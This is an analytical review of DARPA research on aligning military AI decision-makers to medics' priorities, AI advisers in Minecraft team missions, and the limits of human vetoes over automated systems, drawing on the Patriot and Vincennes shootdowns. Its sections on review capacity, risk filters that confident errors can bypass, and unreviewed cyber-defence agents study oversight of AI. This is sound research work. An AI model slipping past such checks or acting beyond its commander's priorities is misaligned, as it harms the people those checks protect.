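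The instructions define an attribute and describe how people who are high or low in it behave. To make the result steadier, Hu and colleagues asked the model the same question five times with the instructions they wanted it to follow and five times with the opposite instructions, then counted each answer from the second set as a vote against that choice. Suppose the model picks the clerk twice and the robber three times when told to reward moral conduct, and picks the robber all five times when told to ignore it. A simple majority of the first five runs would favour the robber. After subtracting the votes against, the clerk has 2 − 0 = 2 and the robber has 3 − 5 = −2, so the clerk wins. The subtraction corrects for the model's tendency to pick the robber regardless of its instructions.

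The table shows how often the best model, Llama 2 13B, chose the option with the intended label.

| Method | Target: high on the attribute | Target: low on the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49% | 51% |
| Instructions alone | 80% | 76% |
| Instructions with votes for and against | 83% | 86% |

Asking the model five times without the opposite instructions did no better than asking once, so the gain came from using those instructions to vote against options. Current models would probably follow the instructions better than this one. But the test was fairly easy, because the options were designed so that their labels would be obvious to people. The test shows that a model can follow a described priority, but matching a real medic with a mixture of priorities is harder.

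The method also has a weakness in how it explains its decisions. The software shows the user the written reasoning from one run, picked at random from those that gave the winning answer. In the example, only two of the ten runs chose to take the clerk, so the user would see the reasoning from one of those two. That reasoning might be sensible, but it would not describe the vote that decided the answer.

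In a later method, a language model scores the options and ordinary software chooses between them. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model read all the options together, write a short reason, and score each option on each attribute. They also gave it five similar scenarios with known scores as a guide. The software then picked the option whose scores were closest to the target. An officer could inspect the scores and would know that they determined the choice. The software can also store the scores and apply them to a new target without running the model again.

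The method's published accuracy is modest, and it was measured on questions that didn't involve triage. Given pairs of chatbot answers, the method with a large model picked the one closer to the target 68% of the time, compared with 57% for instructions alone and 50% for guessing. On moral questions from Reddit, the method scored 59% and instructions alone scored 55%.

Choosing the nearest option also makes mild preferences hard to express. If a scenario has one option that scores 1 for merit focus and another that scores 0, targets of 0.6 and 0.9 both select the option that scores 1. A medic who leans slightly towards judging blame could therefore get an AI that always judges it. Scenarios with intermediate options, or with several attributes that favour different options, would reduce this problem.

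Steering does not require a language model. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) describes software that stores past decisions with the attribute values they express. For each option in a new problem, it finds the most similar past cases, averages their attribute values, and picks the option whose average is closest to the target. An officer could look up those past cases, which could make the software's choices easier to check, but the method needs enough cases that resemble the new one.

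### What military medics preferred

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. Each participant completed the attribute assessment, then saw decisions from an AI aligned with them, a misaligned AI and a baseline AI without steering. Participants rated their trust in each AI and made forced choices about which they would delegate to.

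The aligned AIs matched their targets significantly better than the baseline did on all four attributes, and also when the targets combined all four attributes of real participants.

DARPA had set preliminary goals for both trust and delegation:

| Measure | Goal, first phase | Goal, second phase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aligned AI over the baseline | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Correlation between alignment score and trust rating | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.22 with one attribute, 0.23 with several |

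The correlations are statistically significant but small. A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. DARPA's goals also use the intraclass correlation, which is normally no higher than the ordinary correlation that McVay and colleagues report. On this evidence, the score falls short of even the first-phase goal as a stand-in for trust.

Alignment can have a weak relationship with trust and still produce a strong preference, because people forced to choose may consistently pick an AI they rate only slightly higher. If every medic rated the aligned AI at 3.2 out of 5 and the baseline at 3.0, all of them would choose the aligned AI. Some people also give higher trust ratings than others, which weakens the correlation without affecting anyone's choice between two AIs. The 5% may therefore understate how much alignment matters to a particular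 person. The 85% is somewhat uncertain too, perhaps by five to ten points either way, because it comes from only 64 people.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study for the program, found a similar pattern among civilians. In the study, 263 people without medical training made triage choices and then rated simulated decision-makers that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Agreement raised trust, with correlations of 0.22 among participants from Mechanical Turk and 0.15 among those from Reddit.

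This study also varied whether participants saw an explanation immediately, had to press a button to see it, or got none. People without explanations tended to trust the decision-makers less, but the difference was not significant. According to the abstract, explanations had the greatest effect when the AI already agreed with the participant, but the reported estimates suggest the opposite. The published coefficients imply that, compared with no explanation, a visible one raised the odds of a higher trust rating by about 48% when the AI disagreed and by about 11% when it agreed. None of the tests on explanations was significant, so the study supports neither conclusion. The AI's decision seems to have mattered more to participants than its stated reasons.

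### What a forced choice leaves out

Asking people to choose between an aligned AI and a baseline is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of steering, but it does not measure how many decisions they would hand over, because they cannot choose to keep the decision themselves. If 85 out of 100 medics pick the aligned AI, all 85 might be happy to let it treat their patients, or none of them might be, and they might only dislike it less than the baseline.

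Kitware treats the 85% goal as the share of decisions delegated, but DARPA's solicitation defines it as a preference over a baseline algorithm. Adding a third option to that comparison, "I would decide this myself", would show how much the two measures differ.

People may also react differently when they know that a machine is deciding. DARPA's original design hid whether decisions came from an aligned AI, a baseline AI or a human professional. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used ITM's methods in October 2025 trials, and according to its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants learned only afterwards that the "medics" they had judged were AI. Hiding the source helps keep prejudice about AI out of the comparison. But a soldier in the field would know that an AI was deciding, and earlier research conflicts on how that knowledge affects delegation.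 Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions and another in which they were more willing to delegate to an AI.

Stated preferences may also differ from what people do once a task begins. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues for recording how responsibility moves between the person and the AI during a task. A medic might delegate ten patients to the AI, notice a mistake with the third and take back the rest. That could be better oversight than delegating two patients and never checking on them, but a single choice made beforehand would not reveal either pattern.

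### When the shared priority is a bias

The alignment score measures similarity, so it is equally high whether the shared priority is good or bad. A medic at (0.2, 0.9), who strongly favours patients from the medic's own unit, would perfectly match an AI at (0.2, 0.9). That medic might trust this AI more than any other, but a wounded soldier from a different unit would have good reason to trust it less. In its experiments, ITM asked medics, but not patients, whom they would delegate to.

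Merit focus, which favours the less blameworthy patient, also requires an AI to identify who was to blame, and early reports from a shooting are often wrong. An AI could copy a medic's priority accurately and still favour the wrong patient.

The way the program looks for attributes could make this worse. DARPA acknowledges in its *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that "we need to understand what to align to", and it seeks attributes that generalise and predict trust. But attributes that predict trust need not lead to good decisions. If medics trust people who favour their own unit, affiliation focus would easily meet the trust criterion.

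DARPA plans to model the software on people whom others already trust with critical decisions. This is a sensible way to choose whom to copy, but people trust a senior surgeon partly because of the surgeon's training, record of past cases and willingness to answer for mistakes. Copying the surgeon's priorities does not give the software any of these.

This plan also differs from the experiments, which tested whether people prefer an AI that resembles *them*. A young soldier with an AI modelled on an expert might disagree with the expert about when to leave one patient and search for others. The experiments suggest that the soldier would then trust the AI less, even if the expert's approach was wiser. The hospital surgeon would not have this problem, because the AI would be modelled on its own user.

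Even an AI whose priorities match a decision-maker's perfectly may not be competent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate to an AI should depend on how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take, as well as on its values. A medic might do better with an AI that scores 0.9 for alignment and rarely misjudges bleeding than with one that scores 1.0 and misjudges it in one patient out of ten.

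The strongest reply to the worry about bias is that an unsteered AI is not neutral. Adams and colleagues found that, because of their training, unsteered models leaned towards options that scored high on moral values. Such a model would bring these leanings to triage even though no commander had chosen them. With explicit attributes, a commander can at least see that affiliation focus is set to 0.9 and lower it. The software in *ALIGN* (2025) lets users compare AI decision-makers on triage scenarios, which could reveal an unwanted preference before anyone relies on the AI.

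ITM's attributes may also matter mainly when medical need is equal. Dstl describes affiliation focus as a preference between patients with comparable injuries. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another, so a preference that also affected choices between patients with unequal needs would be a serious problem. Testers could check for this by gradually worsening the condition of the patient from the other unit and seeing when the AI changes its choice.

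DARPA built ethical, legal and social work into the program from the beginning. Its *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses as the teams for policy and outreach, with ethics advisers involved throughout. In the solicitation, DARPA asked for a process for testing the moral and legal implications of design choices during development, and for a draft certification model that sets out the evidence required to approve an algorithm for triage. A certification model could address the bias directly, for example by forbidding algorithms from giving any weight to a patient's unit. But if it relied mainly on alignment and trust, it would have the same gap as the experiments.

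Outside the program, *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* raises concerns about biased data, unprecedented situations, and unclear moral responsibility when an AI's decision leads to a death. Relatives may want to know that the person responsible did their best or feels regret. Aligning the AI more closely with a medic would not meet that wish, and legal responsibility is a matter for military rules.

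### Cyber defence without case-by-case review

DARPA originally planned to move from small-unit triage to mass-casualty triage in the second phase, but later added cyber defence. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the phase began in April 2025 and aims for delegation with the human "off the loop", meaning that no human reviews individual decisions. Kitware is testing agents in simulated networks, some based on language models and others trained by trial and error. It has also added a step that predicts which attributes matter in a given case, so the software can weigh several at once. Neither that page nor Kitware's January 2026 summary reports results from cyber defence.

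The priorities in cyber defence differ from those in triage. Defenders have to balance confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping systems running). Suppose an intruder may have reached the server that holds a field hospital's patient records. Disconnecting the server would protect the records but leave the doctors without them. Commanders would differ on whether to disconnect it at once or wait for better evidence.

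This decision also depends on whether there is an intruder, a factual question that investigators may be able to settle later. Cyber defence could therefore allow a better test than triage does, because researchers could score the AI's detection of attacks for accuracy and its response for alignment. If they measured only whether commanders liked the result, they could not tell an AI with the wrong priorities from one that had misread the evidence.

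Small mismatches between an agent's priorities and its commander's matter more when no one reviews each decision. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 difficult decisions in a night and agrees with its commander on 95% of them. The commander would have made the other 50 differently, and might not hear about any of them until morning. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* concludes that trusting an agent with any problem that might arise requires almost perfect alignment of values and complete trust in the agent's beliefs. Limiting the agent to certain actions, such as disconnecting office computers but never a hospital server, would relax that requirement.

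Priorities can also change overnight. If a new commander takes over, or the hospital suddenly receives 40 casualties and needs its records more than ever, an agent that matched its commander's priorities perfectly the day before may no longer do so. Adams and colleagues' method could switch to new priorities quickly, but someone would have to notice that the old ones were out of date.

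## AI that models its human teammates

An AI with the right priorities can still be a poor teammate if it speaks at the wrong time. At the rescue desk, a warning about fog could change an officer's decision if the officer has not noticed the fog, but it would waste two of the 20 seconds if the officer is already reading the weather report. To judge when a warning would help, the software needs to estimate what the officer knows.

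DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) program funded AI advisers that make such estimates and act on them. Some became fairly good at inferring what people knew, but the experiments with live advisers found no clear improvement in scores across all teams.

### Theory of mind and shared mental models

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what other people believe, want and intend from their actions, and to use those inferences to predict what they will do next. It includes recognising when someone's beliefs are false, so a person with theory of mind expects a colleague who missed a change of plan to keep following the old one.

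A shared mental model is a team's common understanding of its task, its equipment and each member's role. Team members don't all need to know the same things. An engineer and a medic can share a plan to meet at a blocked room even if only the engineer knows that its ceiling may collapse. DARPA's *ASIST* describes forming shared mental models as one of two abilities that are the basis of human collaboration at every scale.

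*Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2021), by the program's managers, Elliott and Sandberg, describes the adviser's job as a cycle. The software observes the people and their surroundings, infers their goals and beliefs, predicts what they will do and need, plans a response, and intervenes. A mistake in an early step can make the final message useless or harmful.

ASIST ran its experiments in the video game Minecraft, mostly as search-and-rescue missions in a damaged building. The game let researchers control what each player knew. In the first study (Huang et al., 2023), 57 people played alone. Rescuing a high-risk victim took 15 seconds and earned 30 points, while rescuing a low-risk victim took 7.5 seconds and earned 10. High-risk victims were therefore worth more per second, but they died after five minutes. The researchers explained this to only two-thirds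 of the players, and taught half of those what a victim detector's beeps meant. The software had to infer from each player's behaviour which of the three kinds of training they had received. Elliott and Sandberg report an accuracy of 80%, where guessing would give about 33%.

### From a marker block to a belief

Teams are harder to model because players influence each other. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) tested an ASIST agent called ToMCAT on teams of three. Players could leave numbered marker blocks outside rooms to inform their teammates. For two of the players, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here". The researchers secretly gave the third player a legend with these meanings swapped, and ToMCAT had to identify that player.

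A simplified version of the calculation shows how it could do so. Suppose that players who see a victim choose the marker their own legend prescribes 80% of the time. Each player starts with a one-in-three chance of having the swapped legend, and each marker changes the odds:

| Evidence so far | Player 1 has the swapped legend | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Player 1 puts marker 2 beside a victim | 11% | 44% | 44% |
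| Player 3 then puts marker 1 beside a victim | 5% | 19% | 76% |

At 76%, an adviser might reasonably suggest that the team check what the markers mean. The real model also had to estimate whether a player had noticed the victim and whether the team had agreed on one legend.

ToMCAT identified the right player in 65% of 52 missions. On another 12 missions, it scored 41% and human observers scored 33%. That is five correct answers against four, so the comparison shows very little. Some of ToMCAT's errors came from players who hardly used the markers or invented their own meanings for them. One player used marker 2 for rooms blocked by rubble, which looked like evidence for the swapped legend because there were no victims nearby.

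### Choosing when to speak

ToMCAT only watched. In the program's third study, advisers also sent text messages to the players during the mission. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, describe one of them, which worked roughly like this:

1. A player, Red, marks a room with a victim inside. A monitoring program counts the marker as a request for help.
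2. Nobody responds. As unanswered requests accumulate, the adviser lowers its estimate of how well the players are supporting each other.
3. Once Red has five unanswered requests, the adviser may send a message suggesting that somebody help Red.
4. The adviser calculates how much each permitted message should improve the team's coordination, motivation and mutual support, and uses this to choose whether to send one.

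Pynadath and colleagues set the strengths of these links by hand, using background knowledge and what they call "significant guesswork".

The companion paper, *Improving Teamwork through a Decision-Theoretic Coach in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Game* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023), describes what happened when the adviser sent this message. In one team, a teammate asked Red what the requests were, Red named a victim and a location, and the teammate treated the victim. In another, Red didn't know what the message meant. Players often used markers as notes to themselves, and the monitoring program had counted these notes as requests.

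Another message pointed out that a player was ignoring a particular teammate's requests, and unresponsiveness then fell in 12 of 18 missions. If the message had no effect and unresponsiveness was equally likely to rise or fall, a result at least this good would occur about one time in eight. The adviser also tended to send the message to teams with unusually many ignored requests, where some improvement was likely anyway. The suggestion to help a player with five unanswered requests did worse, with fewer such cases afterwards in only two of 20 missions.

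A simpler rule for when to give advice had better results. *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023), another DARPA-funded project, had online participants decide whether to defuse each bomb alone or call teammates, who might be far away. The software predicted the participant's choice from past behaviour and compared it with the choice of an expert program. It sent advice only if the two differed and it was confident in its prediction. For example, if it predicted that the participant would call for help when working alone was better, it would recommend working alone and explain that waiting would take too long.

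Among 214 participants, those who received this advice scored significantly higher than those who received general tips, no advice, or expert advice at random moments. The last comparison is the most useful because the researchers matched how often the two groups received advice. But the explanations also differed, since the better-timed advice named a factor the participant seemed to overlook. The task was also much simpler than a real mission, with three facts to consider and two possible actions.

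### Which teams the advisers helped

The third ASIST study had 113 teams of three, each with a medic, an engineer and a transporter. Each team played two 17-minute missions. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and each of six AI advisers worked with another 14.

Having an adviser made little overall difference to the score. Pynadath and colleagues report that even human advisers did not significantly improve scores compared with having none, so the task may have left little room for advice to help. Teams with their own AI adviser scored lowest, although these players had also tended to do worse on earlier tests of gaming skill.

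Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, looked for differences between teams. They pooled the results for the six AI advisers and used tests taken before the missions to classify players by their potential for the task (such as gaming experience) and for teamwork (such as reading emotions from photographs of eyes). They compared teams that were low on both with teams high on both. The weak teams scored better with an AI adviser than with none, and gained about as much as they did from a human adviser. The strong teams may have done slightly worse with an AI adviser.

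This is plausible, because a reminder to mark rooms helps people who forget but distracts people who don't. But the comparison used only about half the teams, and only 15 teams in the whole study had no adviser. So there were probably only a handful of weak teams without an adviser, and one or two bad missions among them could account for much of the apparent benefit. One encouraging result for advisers in general was that teams without one lost more time to players getting trapped in dangerous rooms.

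Two papers by Williams, Bendell and colleagues, *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (2023) and *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (2023), sort the messages by content and give some idea of which types helped. The correlations below are between each type's share of a team's messages and the team's score in its second mission.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
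|---|---|---|
| Information, such as the number of victims ready to move | 3% | 0.32 |
| Mission status, such as the time left | 7% | 0.25 |
| Statements about what a player seems to think or need | 14% | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Encouragement | 30% | −0.24 |

Teams that received more statements about players' minds scored significantly lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Williams and colleagues suggest that such statements may have interfered with the players' own understanding of each other. It is at least as likely that poor play prompted the statements, since an adviser would more often tell a struggling player "it seems you need some help". The other correlations are also uncertain, because the six advisers favoured different types of message and may have differed in other ways.

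Too many messages can be a nuisance, though. In one mission, nobody was listening to the adviser, which a human coach would have noticed, but it still sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times and another piece of praise 11 times, or one message every 18 seconds.

### What players thought of the advisers

DARPA's targets for ASIST included more than 75% of users reporting that they trusted the agent in the second phase, and more than 95% in the third. The third study gives little reason to think the program came close. Pynadath and colleagues found that players trusted the human advisers much more than the AI ones, and distrusted all the AI advisers to some degree. Players distrusted the researchers' own adviser least, even though its teams had the lowest scores. This may be chance, since each adviser had so few teams, but it is a reason not to use trust as a substitute for measuring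 whether an adviser helps.

The fourth study, *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), was much larger. It analyses 1,095 missions in which teams of three, advised by one of two AIs, disposed of bombs. Each player could carry tools in only two of the three colours, and some bombs needed all three. Using the first tool started a 15-second countdown, so a player had to know that a teammate with the missing colour was nearby.

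Players in high-scoring teams thought better of their team, but the score had no significant effect on players' opinion of the adviser. They may not have seen it as part of the team, or may not have held it responsible for the result. Their opinion may still have been well calibrated, since they were right not to give the adviser credit or blame if it made little difference to the score. And the study found no clear gain over what human-only teams might be expected to achieve.

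Teams with more potential rated their adviser as more trustworthy. They also seemed to benefit more from its suggestions about dividing the work, whereas in the third study the weak teams benefited. The tasks and advisers differed, so both results could be right, but together they don't give a good rule for deciding which teams should get an adviser.

Players could answer the advisers only by choosing from a list of replies. The advisers also kept no memory of earlier missions, so one person who played 131 times could still receive advice suited to a beginner. The 1,095 missions came from only 276 people, many of whom played repeatedly, so the study is less informative than one with 1,095 different players would be.

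### Research since ASIST

Adam Fouse of Aptima, which led the evaluation, said in *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (ASU News, 2024) that AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time had been "a bit limited". Current language models could remove some of the obstacles because they can hold a conversation and follow what players say to each other, but they would still have to determine whether a message is worth the interruption.

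A more basic criticism is that the missions may not have required theory of mind. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that advisers could handle ASIST's interactions, perhaps optimally, without reasoning about anyone's mind. For example, an adviser can count the victims waiting for transport and announce the number without knowing what anyone believes. A proper test would need a task in which the right message depends on who knows what, such as the one with the swapped marker legends.

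*MindHelper* (2026) gives robots a task of this kind. The robot has to stay silent when a person's false belief is harmless and step in when it blocks the task. If David wrongly thinks an apple is on the table, the robot waits until he looks for it and can't find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator. Waiting avoids needless interruptions, but it would be a bad rule for the rescue officer, whose false belief about the weather does no visible harm until it is too late to recall Drone 2.

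*TRIBE* (2026) uses transcripts of what ASIST's teams said to predict how well they performed, which could help an adviser recognise a team in trouble.

While ASIST was running, DARPA also funded Aptima and Arizona State University to develop ADAPT (Adaptive Distributed Allocation of Probabilistic Tasks). According to Aptima's *DARPA Contract Extension Fuels Development of Adaptive AI Agents*, ADAPT's agents are meant to work alongside military teams, help commanders decide who does what, and revise plans as conditions change. The contract had reached $1.799 million, and Aptima planned to test the agents with people in ASIST's Minecraft missions. The announcement includes no results. ADAPT is more ambitious than ASIST in that its agents would help carry out missions as well as advise the people doing so.

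### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether "teammate" is the right word for any of these systems. Supporters of the term argue that interdependent work requires each member to predict the others and adjust to them. In the bomb missions, a player who starts on a bomb without the last tool relies on a teammate to arrive within 15 seconds. If software held that tool, it and the player would need to predict each other's moves. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* states that ASIST's goal "was not to design better tools for humans to leverage" but partners people could rely on as they would any good teammate.

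Soares and colleagues define a human-machine team by autonomy, shared goals and knowledge, interdependence and complementary responsibilities. They say it is not exactly like a human team, so supporters of AI teammates don't have to claim that software is like a person. ASIST's advisers fit even this definition poorly, because the program barred them from doing any of the task and players could finish the mission while ignoring every message. The disappointing scores are therefore weak evidence against AI teammates in general.

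Critics such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman object that calling AI a "teammate" invites misplaced trust and blurs responsibility, and that designers should aim for better tools. ASIST gives some support for focusing on tools, since the messages associated with higher scores mostly reported facts, which a good display could do without modeling the players. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that predicting what a person is about to do can make advice more useful, and a tool could do that too.

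The worry about trust is harder to assess. ASIST's players distrusted their AI advisers, so the aim of building partners did not by itself make people too trusting. However, the surveys called the software an "advisor", and no group used the same software labelled "teammate" or "tool". An experiment that changed only the label could settle the matter by measuring how often people accept correct advice (the hit rate) and reject wrong advice (the correct-rejection rate). If "teammate" made people accept more of both correct and wrong advice, the critics' concern would be justified. If people accepted more correct advice and still rejected as much wrong advice, the word would be harmless or even useful.

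Replacing the word "teammate" might not prevent the problem. The *StarCraft II* players in DARPA's explanation program said that their AI helper was "scared" of large enemies, and the Belgian cadets and officers felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when an AI had advised them. Neither experiment depended on calling the AI a teammate. Still, the critics are right that software cannot answer for a bad decision as a human teammate can, so an army that adopts AI teammates has to say which person is responsible for what the AI does.

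## Whether a human can catch the machine's errors

Naming a person who answers for an AI's decisions does little good unless that person can stop a bad one. The usual safeguard is to let a person veto an action that the software proposes or begins. Official inquiries into several shootdowns since 1988 describe people who had the authority to refuse but lacked something else they needed.

### What a veto requires

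| What the reviewer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Independent information | The screen shows only the data the software used, so the reviewer can't see an error in those data |
| Enough time | The deadline passes, or the next recommendation arrives, before the reviewer finishes checking |
| The skill to judge | The reviewer has practised the procedures but has rarely seen the software fail |
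| Authority | The reviewer can object but someone else decides, or an order to stop doesn't reach the people firing |
| No penalty for refusing | Commanders blame a wrong refusal on the reviewer but excuse a wrong approval as following procedure |

A veto can fail if any one of these five is missing. If each were present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be present in about 59%.

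Penalties are probably the hardest to assess from outside. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make it easier to refuse to fire. But in a unit that trains its crews to fire early, crews may have to explain a refusal rather than a decision to fire.

### More recommendations than one person can check

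Suppose software makes a recommendation every 10 seconds and a proper check takes 25 seconds. In an hour, 360 recommendations arrive and one reviewer can check 144 of them, or 40%. The other 216 either go ahead unchecked or lapse, depending on whether the system treats no response as approval.

Suppose also that 5% of the recommendations, or 18 an hour, are wrong, and that a proper check catches 80% of the errors it covers. The table compares six responses, assuming that unchecked recommendations go ahead, that a 10-second glance catches 30% of errors, and that the 40% of cases a risk filter sends to the reviewer contain 75% of the errors.

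| Response | Recommendations checked per hour | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks a random sample | 144 of 360 | 6 | 12 |
| One reviewer glances at everything | 360 of 360, briefly | 5 | 13 |
| One reviewer checks the riskiest cases | 144 of 360 | 11 | 7 |
| Three reviewers check everything | 360 of 360 | 14 | 4 |
| The software slows to one every 25 seconds | 144 of 144 | 6 | 1 |
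| Delegation without review | 0 of 360 | 0 | 18 |

Adding reviewers works best if the full output is needed, but it uses up the staff that the software was supposed to save. The average workload would take two and a half reviewers, so three would be busy 83% of the time and would fall behind in a surge. Slowing the software lets the fewest errors through but produces 216 fewer recommendations an hour. That loss may matter little in planning, where few of the extra options would be used. One reviewer spending 25 seconds on each option would need about two hours to check the roughly 300 options per problem from the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment.

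Filtering by risk is the most attractive option for a single reviewer, but if the filter relies on the software's own confidence, a confident mistake will bypass the reviewer. The filter should also account for how much harm a mistake would do, since a strike near a hospital needs checking more than a supply route does, even if an error is less likely.

Random sampling is poor at stopping individual errors but good at detecting a change in the error rate. If fog raised the rate from 5% to 15%, the reviewer would find about 17 errors an hour instead of 6, and could suspend the software. This makes it sensible to combine sampling with delegation.

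Armies are already changing how many people handle each recommendation. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets in images and other data. With 20 people, the corps performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. If those 20 people handle as many targets, they have about a hundredth of the working time for each one. The larger cell presumably spent much of the extra time gathering data rather than checking, so this alone does not show that checks have become worse. But commanders would need to measure how long a check takes before they could rule that out.

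### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. Unlike modern AI, Patriot's software classified radar contacts by programmed criteria and did not learn from data, but its operators had the same job as a person reviewing an AI's advice.

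The British inquiry is the more informative, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. The US military released only a short summary on the F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describe that summary.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
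|---|---|---|
| Machine error | The software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, using criteria that were too broad. The aircraft's identification system had also failed | Patriot units took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The summary does not explain why |
| Training and organisation | The battery lacked some identification codes and a direct link to its headquarters. Its training stressed fast reactions and trust in the system | Two batteries and a command centre reinforced each other's mistake |
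| Crew decision | The crew had about a minute and fired in self-defence, within the rules | Soldiers broke standard launch procedures, which the summary does not specify |

In the Tornado case, the battery's crew had little independent information. An aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system responds to a coded radio query to show that the aircraft is friendly. The Tornado's system did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A second, unencrypted type of code might have helped, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

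The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. Waiting would have been right, but the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence. Few crews seem likely to hold fire when what looks like a missile is coming straight at them.

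The F/A-18 case involved more people, but they did not catch the error. One battery reported the aircraft as a missile, and the command centre agreed. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The operators seem to have treated the reports as independent evidence, but units with similar equipment and training can easily make the same mistake.

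The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. It would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew that knew only the one-in-10,000 error rate would have trusted the alarms far too much.

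Operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. Software updates did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. Crews instead practised "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

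Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they largely did what the Army had trained them to do. That seems fair for the crew that shot down the Tornado. It is harder to judge for the F/A-18, because the summary does not specify which procedures the soldiers broke. In both cases, blaming either the machine or human error would overlook decisions made years earlier about what crews should know and practise.

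### The Vincennes and the opposite mistake

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar data and helps control weapons. Unlike in the Patriot cases, the Aegis data were right about the most important facts, but the crew misread them.

The Pentagon first said that the aircraft was diving outside its usual air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing and had stayed inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Kahn and colleagues make the stronger claim that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Even without that claim, the ship's data pointed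 towards an airliner, and the crew acted as if they were under attack.

Telling crews to trust automation more might have saved Flight 655, but it would make accidents like the Patriot crew's shootdown of the Tornado more likely. Telling them to trust it less would have the opposite effect. The *Vincennes* crew needed a way to notice that its beliefs contradicted the data, such as a display that made it obvious that the aircraft was climbing, while the Patriot crew needed information that its own system did not have.

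### Who changes their mind, and when

Inquiries cover decisions that ended in disaster, so they can't show how often people catch a machine's errors or wrongly overrule its good advice. Experiments can measure both, though usually with participants who have never operated a weapon.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

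People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Random advice contradicts a person's answer about half the time, so these groups gave in to roughly 40%, 50% and 32% of the advice that contradicted them.

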